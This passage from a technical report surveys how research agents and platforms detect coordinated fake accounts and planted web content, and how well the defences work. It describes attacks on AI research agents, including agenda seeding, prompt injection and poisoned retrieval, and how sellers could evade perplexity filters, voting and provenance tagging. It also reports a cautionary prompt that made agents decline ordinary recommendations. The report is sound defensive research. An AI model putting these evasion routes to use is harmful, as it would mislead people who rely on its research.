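FRAUDAR looks for a densely linked group of accounts and targets, such as fake accounts and their paying customers. It starts with the whole network, repeatedly removes whichever account or target contributes least to the density, and returns the densest group found along the way. That group is always at least half as dense as the densest one that exists. A fake account's links to celebrities don't change the density of the group, because the celebrities are outside it. Links to popular targets also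 get less weight, because many honest people have them.

On a 2009 copy of Twitter with 41.7 million users, FRAUDAR found 4,031 accounts that had made 68% of all possible follows to a set of 4,313 accounts. The researchers checked samples of 125 from each group without knowing which accounts FRAUDAR had picked. They classed 57% of the followers and 40% of the followed accounts as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of other accounts with similar numbers of followers. Most of the followers whose profiles were available had advertised follower-buying services. The paper's summary overstates this finding by applying it to the detected accounts as a whole.

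Fake accounts avoid detection better by spreading their activity more thinly than by using camouflage. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) reports that FRAUDAR is less effective when fake accounts are less synchronized. A campaign with four posts about one filter is even more thinly spread and would never form a dense group.

### Networks of similar behaviour

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) describe a more general method in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. An investigator picks a type of trace that independent people would rarely have in common, such as an unusual image, and connects each account to the traces it left. The investigator then links accounts to each other, with stronger links between accounts whose traces are more similar. Popular traces can count for less, since posting the same famous photograph is weak evidence of coordination.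 Finally, the investigator removes the weak links and examines the groups of accounts that remain.

The researchers tried this on five kinds of Twitter data.

| Shared trace | Data | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Account names passed between users | 54 million records from a bot-checking service | 7,879 linked accounts |
| Images | 2,945 accounts posting about the Hong Kong protests | Three groups with 315 accounts, for and against the protests |
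| Order of hashtags | Posts around the 2018 US midterm elections | 1,809 accounts in 617 daily groups |
| Reposts | 11,669 accounts posting about Syria's White Helmets | Separate groups for and against the organisation |
| Posting in the same half-hour | 887,239 accounts posting about cryptocurrencies | Groups that seemed to be inflating coin prices, along with other spam |

With the hashtag test, Pacheco and colleagues anticipated that campaigns would use language models to paraphrase their messages. They guessed that the hashtags would stay the same because hashtags determine who sees a post. Planted forum comments have no hashtags, but they do need to name the product. An investigator can start by searching for that name, though honest customers use it too.

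The largest hashtag group on one day had 404 accounts, all posting through an app that addressed President Trump whenever someone died from gun violence. The method correctly identified them as coordinated, but their owners may have been gun control supporters who chose to use the app. Pacheco and colleagues stress that their method can't determine whether coordination is malicious, and that similar content alone isn't evidence of coordination, since the share buttons on news sites produce identical messages. In two of the three cases they could check, a bot detector rated most of the coordinated accounts as human-like.

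### Sockpuppet investigations

A sockpuppet is an account run by someone who also runs at least one other. *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (2013) describes Wikipedia's formal procedure for exposing them. Any editor can open a case by submitting evidence, such as that the accounts edit the same articles, vote the same way or appeared at about the same time. An administrator then compares the accounts' behaviour. If the evidence is strong but more is needed, a smaller group of trusted editors, called check users, can look up private data such as the IP addresses the accounts logged in from. Wikipedia bans confirmed sockpuppets indefinitely.

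Putting the public evidence first protects editors' privacy, but it depends on someone already being suspicious. The Zhemao hoaxes, which involved extra accounts, came to light because a reader had the references checked.

*An Army of Me* (2017), a study of online discussion communities, found that pairs of sockpuppets write more like each other than like ordinary users. Similar style is probably a weaker clue now, because one person using a language model can give each account its own style. The study also found that one account supported the other in 30% of pairs and attacked it in 10%, so a search for accounts that praise each other would miss most pairs.

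*Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) separates sockpuppets, which a person operates, from bot campaigns, which software operates, but notes that human-like text from language models makes the two harder to tell apart. The kind of account that posts the claim hardly matters for Tarnwell's purposes.

### Accounts run by language models

Antonakaki and Ioannidis report that researchers have observed networks of automated accounts posting generated text on real platforms. They also describe BotSim, a simulated network of this kind, on which detectors trained on older data lost accuracy.

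One response is to combine text with behaviour. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes FraudSquad, which looks for generated spam reviews by adding embeddings of the text to a network of reviews. Such a program could flag accounts that post at the same times and write in similar ways, even if neither sign would be enough alone. This should make evasion harder, since an attacker has to vary both, but the program needs the same platform data as the older methods.

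Social media campaigns can be very large. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examines 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X, which published 495 million posts between May 2024 and March 2026, or about 670 per account. This volume doesn't show that language models wrote the posts, but it gives behavioural detection methods plenty of data. Seeding can also succeed with far fewer posts, as it did with the 13 that the Fudan researchers bought.

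### What platforms see and what agents see

Most of these methods depend on records that only a platform has. A forum's operator knows when each account logged in and from where, how it voted, and what it posted and later deleted. A research agent has the text and perhaps a date and a user name.

| Method | Use to a platform | Use to a research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate detection | Finds copies until someone rewords them | The same, but only among the pages it retrieved |
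| Matching by meaning | Finds loud campaigns | Groups pages that agree, honest or not |
| Review groups | Finds groups that work together repeatedly | Possible only where reviewers' histories are public |
| Lockstep detection | Finds large groups acting at similar times | None without bulk data |
| Networks of similar accounts | Finds groups for a person to examine | Very limited, since it sees few posts per account |
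| Sockpuppet investigation | Can use public behaviour and private login data | Can use only public behaviour |

An agent could fill some of these gaps by opening the profile of whoever posted a claim. A customer who has praised one filter and written nothing else deserves less trust, and an account that has praised a different industry's products every month deserves even less. But each profile requires another fetch, some sites hide profiles or block agents, and the seeding firm's older accounts might look genuine in a quick check.

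The agent's one advantage over any single platform is that it reads across sites. The forum has one comment from Tarnwell's fake customer, the review site has one review, and the two blogs may be on domains that no moderator checks, so none of these operators has a group to detect. The agent may be the only party that reads all four texts together, but it lacks the login records that could connect them. A search engine is better placed than the agent or the platforms because it can compare a claim across the millions of pages it has indexed, although it can't see the forum's login records either.

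### The cost of accusing real customers

All of these methods sometimes flag honest people, and the share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how rare manipulation is. Of the groups judged in Mukherjee and colleagues' study, 62 to 71% were not spam, even though all the members of each group had reviewed at least three of the same products. Honest reviewers can overlap this way because people with similar tastes buy similar things. A program that catches 90% of spam groups and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones would be right in about 85% of its flags if 38% of the groups were spam, but in only about 8% if 1% were spam.

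Most of the genuine accounts that detectors wrongly flag belong to enthusiasts, because they behave most like accounts in a coordinated campaign. They post often, praise the same products and respond quickly to news. Suppose 10,000 accounts discuss water filters, of which 50 are fake and 500 belong to enthusiasts. Suppose also that a detector flags 45 of the fake accounts, 20% of the enthusiasts and 1% of everyone else.

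| Accounts | Total | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fake | 50 | 45 |
| Enthusiasts | 500 | 100 |
| Other honest users | 9,450 | about 95 |

Only 45 of the 240 flagged accounts, or 19%, are fake. The false-positive rate is 20% among the forum's most useful members, but a test on randomly chosen honest accounts would show a rate of only 2%. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that random sampling inflates the results of bot detectors in this way. It recommends testing detectors on very active but harmless users, and on data from a later period than the training data.

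The right threshold for flagging an account depends on what happens to the account afterwards. A platform that bans people needs strong evidence, which is presumably one reason Facebook chose settings that made false positives very rare. An agent can act on weaker evidence, because it can keep the posts and count them as one source. But merging independent reports by mistake can also do harm. In the earlier example of ten customers whose filters leaked, it would leave the probability of a fault at 1.5% instead of 37%, and the homeowner might never hear about the leak.

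A seller could post reworded copies of real complaints about its product so that an agent mistakes the whole group for a coordinated campaign and discounts the real complaints too.

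## Defences inside the research agent

A research agent decides which pages to read, what to search for next and how much weight to give each source, but it can't ban accounts or check where their users logged in from. Researchers have tried to block planted claims at each of those three steps.

### Refusing to read forums

The simplest defence is to ignore sites that strangers can edit. This keeps an edit to a popular thread from reaching the agent, provided the thread is on a blocked site. To see what the agent loses, Zhang and colleagues blocked eight sites in Co-STORM, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and ran their 176 questions again.

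Co-STORM's sources fell from 12.5 to 10.2 per question and its citations from 14.9 to 12.9. It didn't search more to replace the lost sources. The average quality of the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a scale of 1 to 5.

The researchers are right to distrust that small loss. A language model graded the reports on coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and its grades mostly reflect how well the writing model combines whatever material it has. A report on lead filters can read just as well without the accounts of the three owners whose cartridges cracked. A second measure, source diversity, fell from 0.604 to 0.585, but it doesn't fully capture the difference between a first-hand account and a manufacturer's page.

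According to the paper's abstract, blocking degrades the reports. This is plausible, but these figures are not enough to show it. A better test would use questions that mainly owners can answer, such as which filters leak after a year, and count the correct answers.

Blocking also misses some planted content. A blocklist that included the forum would remove Tarnwell's post there, but Tarnwell's two blogs and its post on a small review site would probably get through.

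### Screening the text

An agent could instead read every site and discard text that looks planted. Some older attacks on document collections are easy to spot this way because they use strings of words chosen to rank highly, which often read like gibberish. A filter can remove gibberish by discarding text with high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 300 genuine snippets and 300 snippets of similar length that contained planted text. They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random planted snippet as more suspicious than a random genuine one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

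The best of three detectors scored 0.675, and only by treating low perplexity as suspicious, because the planted text was more fluent than typical forum posts. An ordinary filter, which discards high-perplexity text, would therefore score about 0.325, which is worse than chance.

Reversing the filter wouldn't help much. If the perplexity scores follow bell curves with the published averages and spreads, a threshold that catches half the planted snippets also discards about 31% of the genuine ones. Tarnwell could also add a few typos to get past the filter.

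Pan and colleagues had more success with a perplexity filter. In a test of only ten questions, it lowered PRISM, their measure of how much of a report repeats planted material, from 38.5% to 29.3%. *SCI-Defense*, a 2026 study that Luo and colleagues summarise, found that perplexity filters, content safety classifiers and paraphrasing caught no text that manipulates through its meaning.

The agent could instead use a language model to screen each snippet. Zhang and colleagues calculate that this would increase the number of model calls by 33 to 61%, or by 7 to 11% if the agent screened only user-generated pages. They didn't measure how accurate the screening would be. A smaller classifier would use less compute, but it would need labelled examples of planted and genuine posts, and they know of no such collection.

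Screening works much better against prompt injection than against planted content that gives no instructions. Luo and colleagues used a model to screen pages for text written to command an AI system. The screen caught every page with a planted instruction and blocked no honest pages, though it raised the cost of each run by about 69%. It flagged none of the pages in their agenda seeding attack, which introduces an invented metric and gives no instructions.

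### Keeping the agent to its question

Some security systems protect an agent by fixing its plan before it reads anything untrusted. A research agent can't work this way because it has to change its plan as it reads. Pan and colleagues let the plan change but use what they call root query anchoring, repeating the user's original question whenever the agent writes new subtasks or follow-up questions.

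The table compares it with three other defences on the same ten questions, with five planted pages each.

| Defence | PRISM | Report quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 0.500 |
| Perplexity filter | 29.3% | 0.497 |
| Paraphrasing | 24.6% | 0.489 |
| Retrieving more documents | 23.9% | 0.506 |
| Repeating the original question | 18.3% | 0.617 |

Repeating the question did best on both measures. The quality score compares a report with a reference report, and 0.5 means that the two are equally good. The undefended agent scored exactly 0.5000, which suggests that its own reports served as the reference. If so, the score shows that the defence produced better reports than an undefended agent under attack, but not how it affects reports when there is no attack.

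The new prompt also asks for subtasks that cover different periods, places, causes and contrasts. This variety may explain some of the improvement, because an agent that explores a topic from several sides will find more pages without planted claims.

Luo and colleagues tested a different kind of anchoring. Their program compares each follow-up query with the user's question and drops the query if the two are too far apart in meaning. They set the threshold to keep 90% of the queries an agent writes when nobody is attacking it. The share of runs in which the agent searched for the invented metric fell from 75.6% to 54.4%, but the agent made the attacker's product its top pick just as often.

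Queries about the invented metric are close to the subject of the research. The threshold dropped 39% of them and 9% of ordinary queries, so a stricter setting would soon have blocked a lot of useful research. The agent also often found the metric pages with its first general queries, before there were any follow-up queries to drop.

This result doesn't refute Pan and colleagues, who add a reminder and discard nothing. But their reminder might not have helped here either, because someone who asks for the best power station would presumably want to know about a quality that most reviewers overlook. Pan and colleagues also warn that an attacker could keep planted pages among the best matches by borrowing the wording of the likely question.

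### Asking each source separately

An agent normally gives the model all its pages in one prompt, so a persuasive planted page can change how the model interprets the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) prevents this with a system called RobustRAG, which has the model answer separately from each page or small group of pages and then combines the answers.

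Majority voting is the simplest way to combine them. Suppose a search returns k pages, of which the attacker has planted m. The planted pages push the m lowest-ranked honest pages off the list, which leaves k − m honest votes. The attacker can add at most m votes to any answer, so the outcome is safe if

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > m

where both counts include only the honest pages. This holds whatever the planted pages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

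Suppose there are ten honest pages about which filter is best at removing lead. Six name filter A, two name filter B and two give no answer. The table shows what remains when planted pages replace the lowest-ranked ones. It assumes that the last four pages, from the bottom up, name A, no filter, A and A.

| Planted pages | Honest votes for A | Honest votes for B | A's lead | Is A certain to win? |
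|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | No |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | No |

An attacker with two planted pages can give B at most four votes against A's five. With three, an attacker who supports B wins by five votes to four. Tarnwell's own filter has no honest votes, so three planted pages aren't enough for it to win. But Tarnwell's campaign has four, which would beat A by four votes to three.

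Votes are harder to count when the answers are sentences. RobustRAG's keyword method extracts the important words from each answer, counts each word once per answer and keeps those that appear often enough. The model then writes a final answer from only those words. If a word must appear in three answers to be kept, two planted pages aren't enough to get Tarnwell's name into the final answer.

Three mentions can be enough for a planted name to survive RobustRAG's filtering, and the name then has more influence than it would in a vote. RobustRAG gives the model the surviving words in alphabetical order, without their counts, so a name with three mentions looks as well supported as one with five.

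A second method, for longer texts, combines the answers one word at a time. The model predicts the next word from each page separately, and the program adds up the probabilities. A single page can add at most 1 to any word's total, whatever it says. If the top two totals are too close, the program can use the word the model predicts without any pages.

Xiang and colleagues tested their defence, RobustRAG, mostly with one planted page among ten. On one set of questions, it answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote. RobustRAG also cut the success rate of two known attacks from over 90% to about 10%. The proof is stronger evidence than the results against known attacks, because a new attack can't invalidate it.

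Xiang and colleagues argue that an attacker is unlikely to control many of the top results because search engines are fairly reliable. This seems reasonable for a popular query, but in a data void one seller may have written most of the pages. The researchers acknowledge that no method can work from the retrieved pages alone unless the useful honest pages outnumber the planted ones.

Voting has two further problems in research agents. One page may give the certification standard and another the test results, so a model given only one of them can't answer a question that needs both. Luo and colleagues also point out that the guarantee covers only one round of retrieval. If planted text changes the agent's next query, that search may return many more planted pages than the guarantee allows.

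Generating a separate answer from each page and then taking a vote might still help against agenda seeding. A model given only an honest review never sees the invented metric, so the metric can't change its vote. Even the answer based on the bait page would be a vote for the best product, because the page recommends that product. Luo and colleagues didn't test voting as a defence.

### One vote per page, site or origin

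Tarnwell won the vote because each of its four pages counted separately. An agent could instead count one vote per site, or one per origin, meaning a person or organisation that reached its answer independently.

Suppose the three remaining pages for filter A are a laboratory test and two threads on one forum, in which different owners describe their own water tests. The two pages for B come from unrelated sites. Tarnwell's post is on a different forum, and its other three pages are on three more sites.

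| Counting by | Filter A | Filter B | Tarnwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Site | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Origin | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Counting by site makes the result worse, because the two honest owners posted on the same forum and are counted as one, while Tarnwell keeps all its votes. It would help against a seller who put many pages on one domain, but new domains are cheap. If Tarnwell had posted on that forum too, the agent would also have to decide which of the forum's opinions to count.

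Counting by origin gives the right answer but requires the agent to know that one company wrote all four pages. RobustRAG could use that knowledge because it can already take one answer from each group of pages, although Xiang and colleagues group neighbouring search results. If an agent grouped pages by suspected origin, the limit on planted pages would become a limit on dishonest origins, which is much harder for a seller to exceed. The guarantee would then depend on how accurate the grouping was, and an attacker could try to make honest pages look related so that they shared a vote.

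### Telling the agent to check

The easiest defence is to tell the model to be careful. Bi and colleagues reran all ten of their models with a prompt that warned about manipulated evidence. The table shows the models' average rate of endorsing an invented brand after encountering it, and how often they successfully checked the brand against a new, honest page.

| Support for the false claim | Fooled, ordinary prompt | Fooled, cautionary prompt | Checked, ordinary prompt | Checked, cautionary prompt |
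|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | 43.4% | 28.6% | about 2% | 17.1% |
| Natural context | 48.0% | 36.2% | about 2% | 17.1% |
| Apparent corroboration | 51.0% | 38.8% | about 2% | 17.2% |

The warning helped some models far more than others. In runs with apparent corroboration, it cut Kimi K3's rate from 35.9% to 18.8%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's only from 46.8% to 42.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 became very good at recognising manipulated evidence, averaging 1.92 out of 2 across the three levels, but it still endorsed the invented brand in a third of those runs.

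With the cautionary prompt, agents dropped a brand they had accepted in 17 of the 23 runs where such a recovery was possible: nine of 11 with bare assertions, six of nine with natural context and two of three with apparent corroboration. Bi and colleagues conclude that checking rarely turns into recovery, but recovery was rare mainly because few runs reached the point where it was possible.

Recovery also can't explain most of the benefit, because the cautionary prompt prevented roughly 240 endorsements in about 1,850 exposed runs and there were only 17 recoveries. Agents probably became more reluctant to accept an unfamiliar brand in the first place.

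With this caution, the models made 1.8 more searches and page visits per question and used about 25% more tokens, the units of text that models process. A judge also rated every model's answers as less useful when planted pages were present, by up to 0.27 points on a scale from 0 to 2. Without planted pages, the average rating stayed at 1.42.

### What caution costs honest products

Luo and colleagues tested four defences with Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, using 160 runs for each figure. Each question had one correct answer, so they could measure whether a cautious agent still found the right product, which a usefulness rating may not show.

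| Defence | Best product chosen, no attack | Target chosen, agenda seeding | Best product chosen, agenda seeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20.0% | 73.1% |
| Injection detection | 100% | 20.0% | 73.1% |
| Query anchoring | 100% | 20.0% | 75.0% |
| Verification prompt | 86.2% | 8.8% | 66.2% |
| Provenance tagging | 100% | 15.0% | 78.1% |

The verification prompt told the agent to cross-check its sources, distrust metrics that only a few sources mention and rely only on claims with several independent sources. It cut the attack's success rate by more than half, but it also made the agent choose the best product less often, even during an attack. The agent refused to give a top pick in 12.5% of runs without an attack and 22.5% of runs with one.

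Whether this is a good trade depends on how common attacks are. Suppose sellers have seeded the results for 100 of 10,000 shopping questions. At these rates, the prompt would save about 11 users from the attacker's product, while about 1,370 others would no longer get the right recommendation. That might be acceptable if the wrong product could poison someone, but it is hard to justify for robot vacuums. An agent could use the strict prompt only for questions about health or safety, or only when something in its sources looked suspicious.

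The verification prompt may also reduce accuracy more in some models than in others. With the prompt and no attack, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose the best product in only 76.2% of runs, although it had been the hardest model to fool without any defence. Kimi-K3, which the researchers tested less extensively, never chose the target with the prompt, compared with six times in 20 runs without it.

### Tracking where a search came from

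Provenance tagging, which Luo and colleagues designed, reserves its caution for a particular kind of search. It works in three steps:

1. Before each follow-up search, the program looks for a named concept in the query, such as an acronym or a capitalised phrase. If only one site has mentioned that concept so far, the program marks the search as prompted by a single source.
2. Pages the agent first finds through that search carry the same mark in its notes.
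3. When the agent writes the report, it must not let a criterion or claim decide the outcome if only marked pages support it.

The rule discounts these pages because the agent selected them by the concept's name, so their agreement doesn't show that the concept matters.

In the experiment, tagging reduced the number of runs in which the agent chose the target from 32 to 24 and caused no new failures. It added almost no overhead, and when there was no attack, the agent still chose the best product in every run.

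Tagging's main weakness is that it seldom applied. The program marked a search in only 21% of the agenda seeding runs, or about 34. At its usual success rate of 20%, the attack would have fooled the agent in about seven of those runs, close to the eight failures that tagging prevented. This suggests that tagging may work well when it applies. Often, however, the agent had already found both the guide and the technical explainer with its first queries, so two sites had mentioned the metric before it searched for the name.

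An attacker who knows the rule can arrange this deliberately. When Luo and colleagues replaced the explainer with a second bait page on another domain, the attack succeeded in 18.8% of runs without tagging and 17.5% with it. The rule counts each site as a separate origin. An attacker might also avoid the rule by describing the invented quality in ordinary lower-case words, because the program looks only for names.

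### Comparing finished reports

An agent could check its finished report for manipulation, but manipulated reports can closely resemble clean ones. Zhang and colleagues compared each successfully manipulated report with a clean report on the same question. For Co-STORM, the average similarity was 0.857, compared with 0.723 between clean reports on different questions within the same topic.

Different questions produce different reports, so this baseline makes manipulation look harder to detect. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have been fairer. But the conclusion is probably right, since one extra recommendation hardly changes the overall meaning of a 500-word report. A real agent also wouldn't have a report it knew to be clean to compare against.

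Comparing only the recommendations might work better. An agent could write one report with user-generated pages and one without, then flag any product recommended only in the first. This would catch a product promoted only on forums, but it would take roughly twice the compute and would also flag good products that only their owners have written about.

### Defences that attackers know about

Luo and colleagues surveyed 34 studies, of which 14 test a defence. Almost none of those 14 test it against an attacker who has adapted to it. A defence that does well in its first test may therefore fail once sellers learn how it works, as provenance tagging did when its designers added a second site.

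*GEO Defender* (2026) tries to cover more of the process than earlier work by combining protections from retrieval to the final answer, but the survey lists it as tested in simulation on AI search engines, not on research agents. *SafeGEO*, another recent study, examines defences for shopping recommendations. According to Bi and colleagues, its agents don't adapt their searches over several rounds, so its results may not carry over to an agent whose next query depends on what it has just read.

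### What an independence check would need

Luo and colleagues conclude that counting sites isn't enough and suggest looking at links between publishers, page histories and when a claim first appeared. An agent would have to combine these signals, and some are easier to get than others.

| Information | What it could show | Where an agent might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls each site or account | One seller behind several pages | Domain records, public profiles |
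| When each page first made the claim | A burst of posts, or the earliest source | Dated posts, web archives |
| Earlier versions of the page | A claim added to an old, trusted page | Edit histories, web archives |
| How the author knows | A first-hand test or a reprinted press release | The page itself |
| What else the sites have in common | The same sites promoting several products | A large index of web pages |
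| Who promoted the metric | A seller who benefits from the comparison | Early pages that mention it |

Much of this evidence will be missing or misleading. Domain records may hide the owner, archives have gaps, and a planted review can describe a water test that never happened. The agent will rarely be able to prove that two pages have the same origin, so the check should estimate how strongly their errors depend on each other. It should give this estimate as a number, because the strong models that Shao and colleagues tested used a number far better than a description.

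A rough estimate of the correlation can be enough. Under the formula for the effective number of sources, three pages for filter A whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 count as 2.5 independent sources. If the agent estimates a correlation of 0.8 for Tarnwell's four pages, they count as about 1.2. Filter A has more effective sources as long as the estimate for Tarnwell is above 0.2.

If the agent also estimates only 0.1 for Tarnwell, the four pages are worth 3.1 sources and Tarnwell has more support. Likewise, if filter A's three pages all repeat one laboratory's result, they are worth a single source, and the agent needs to find out how that laboratory did its test.
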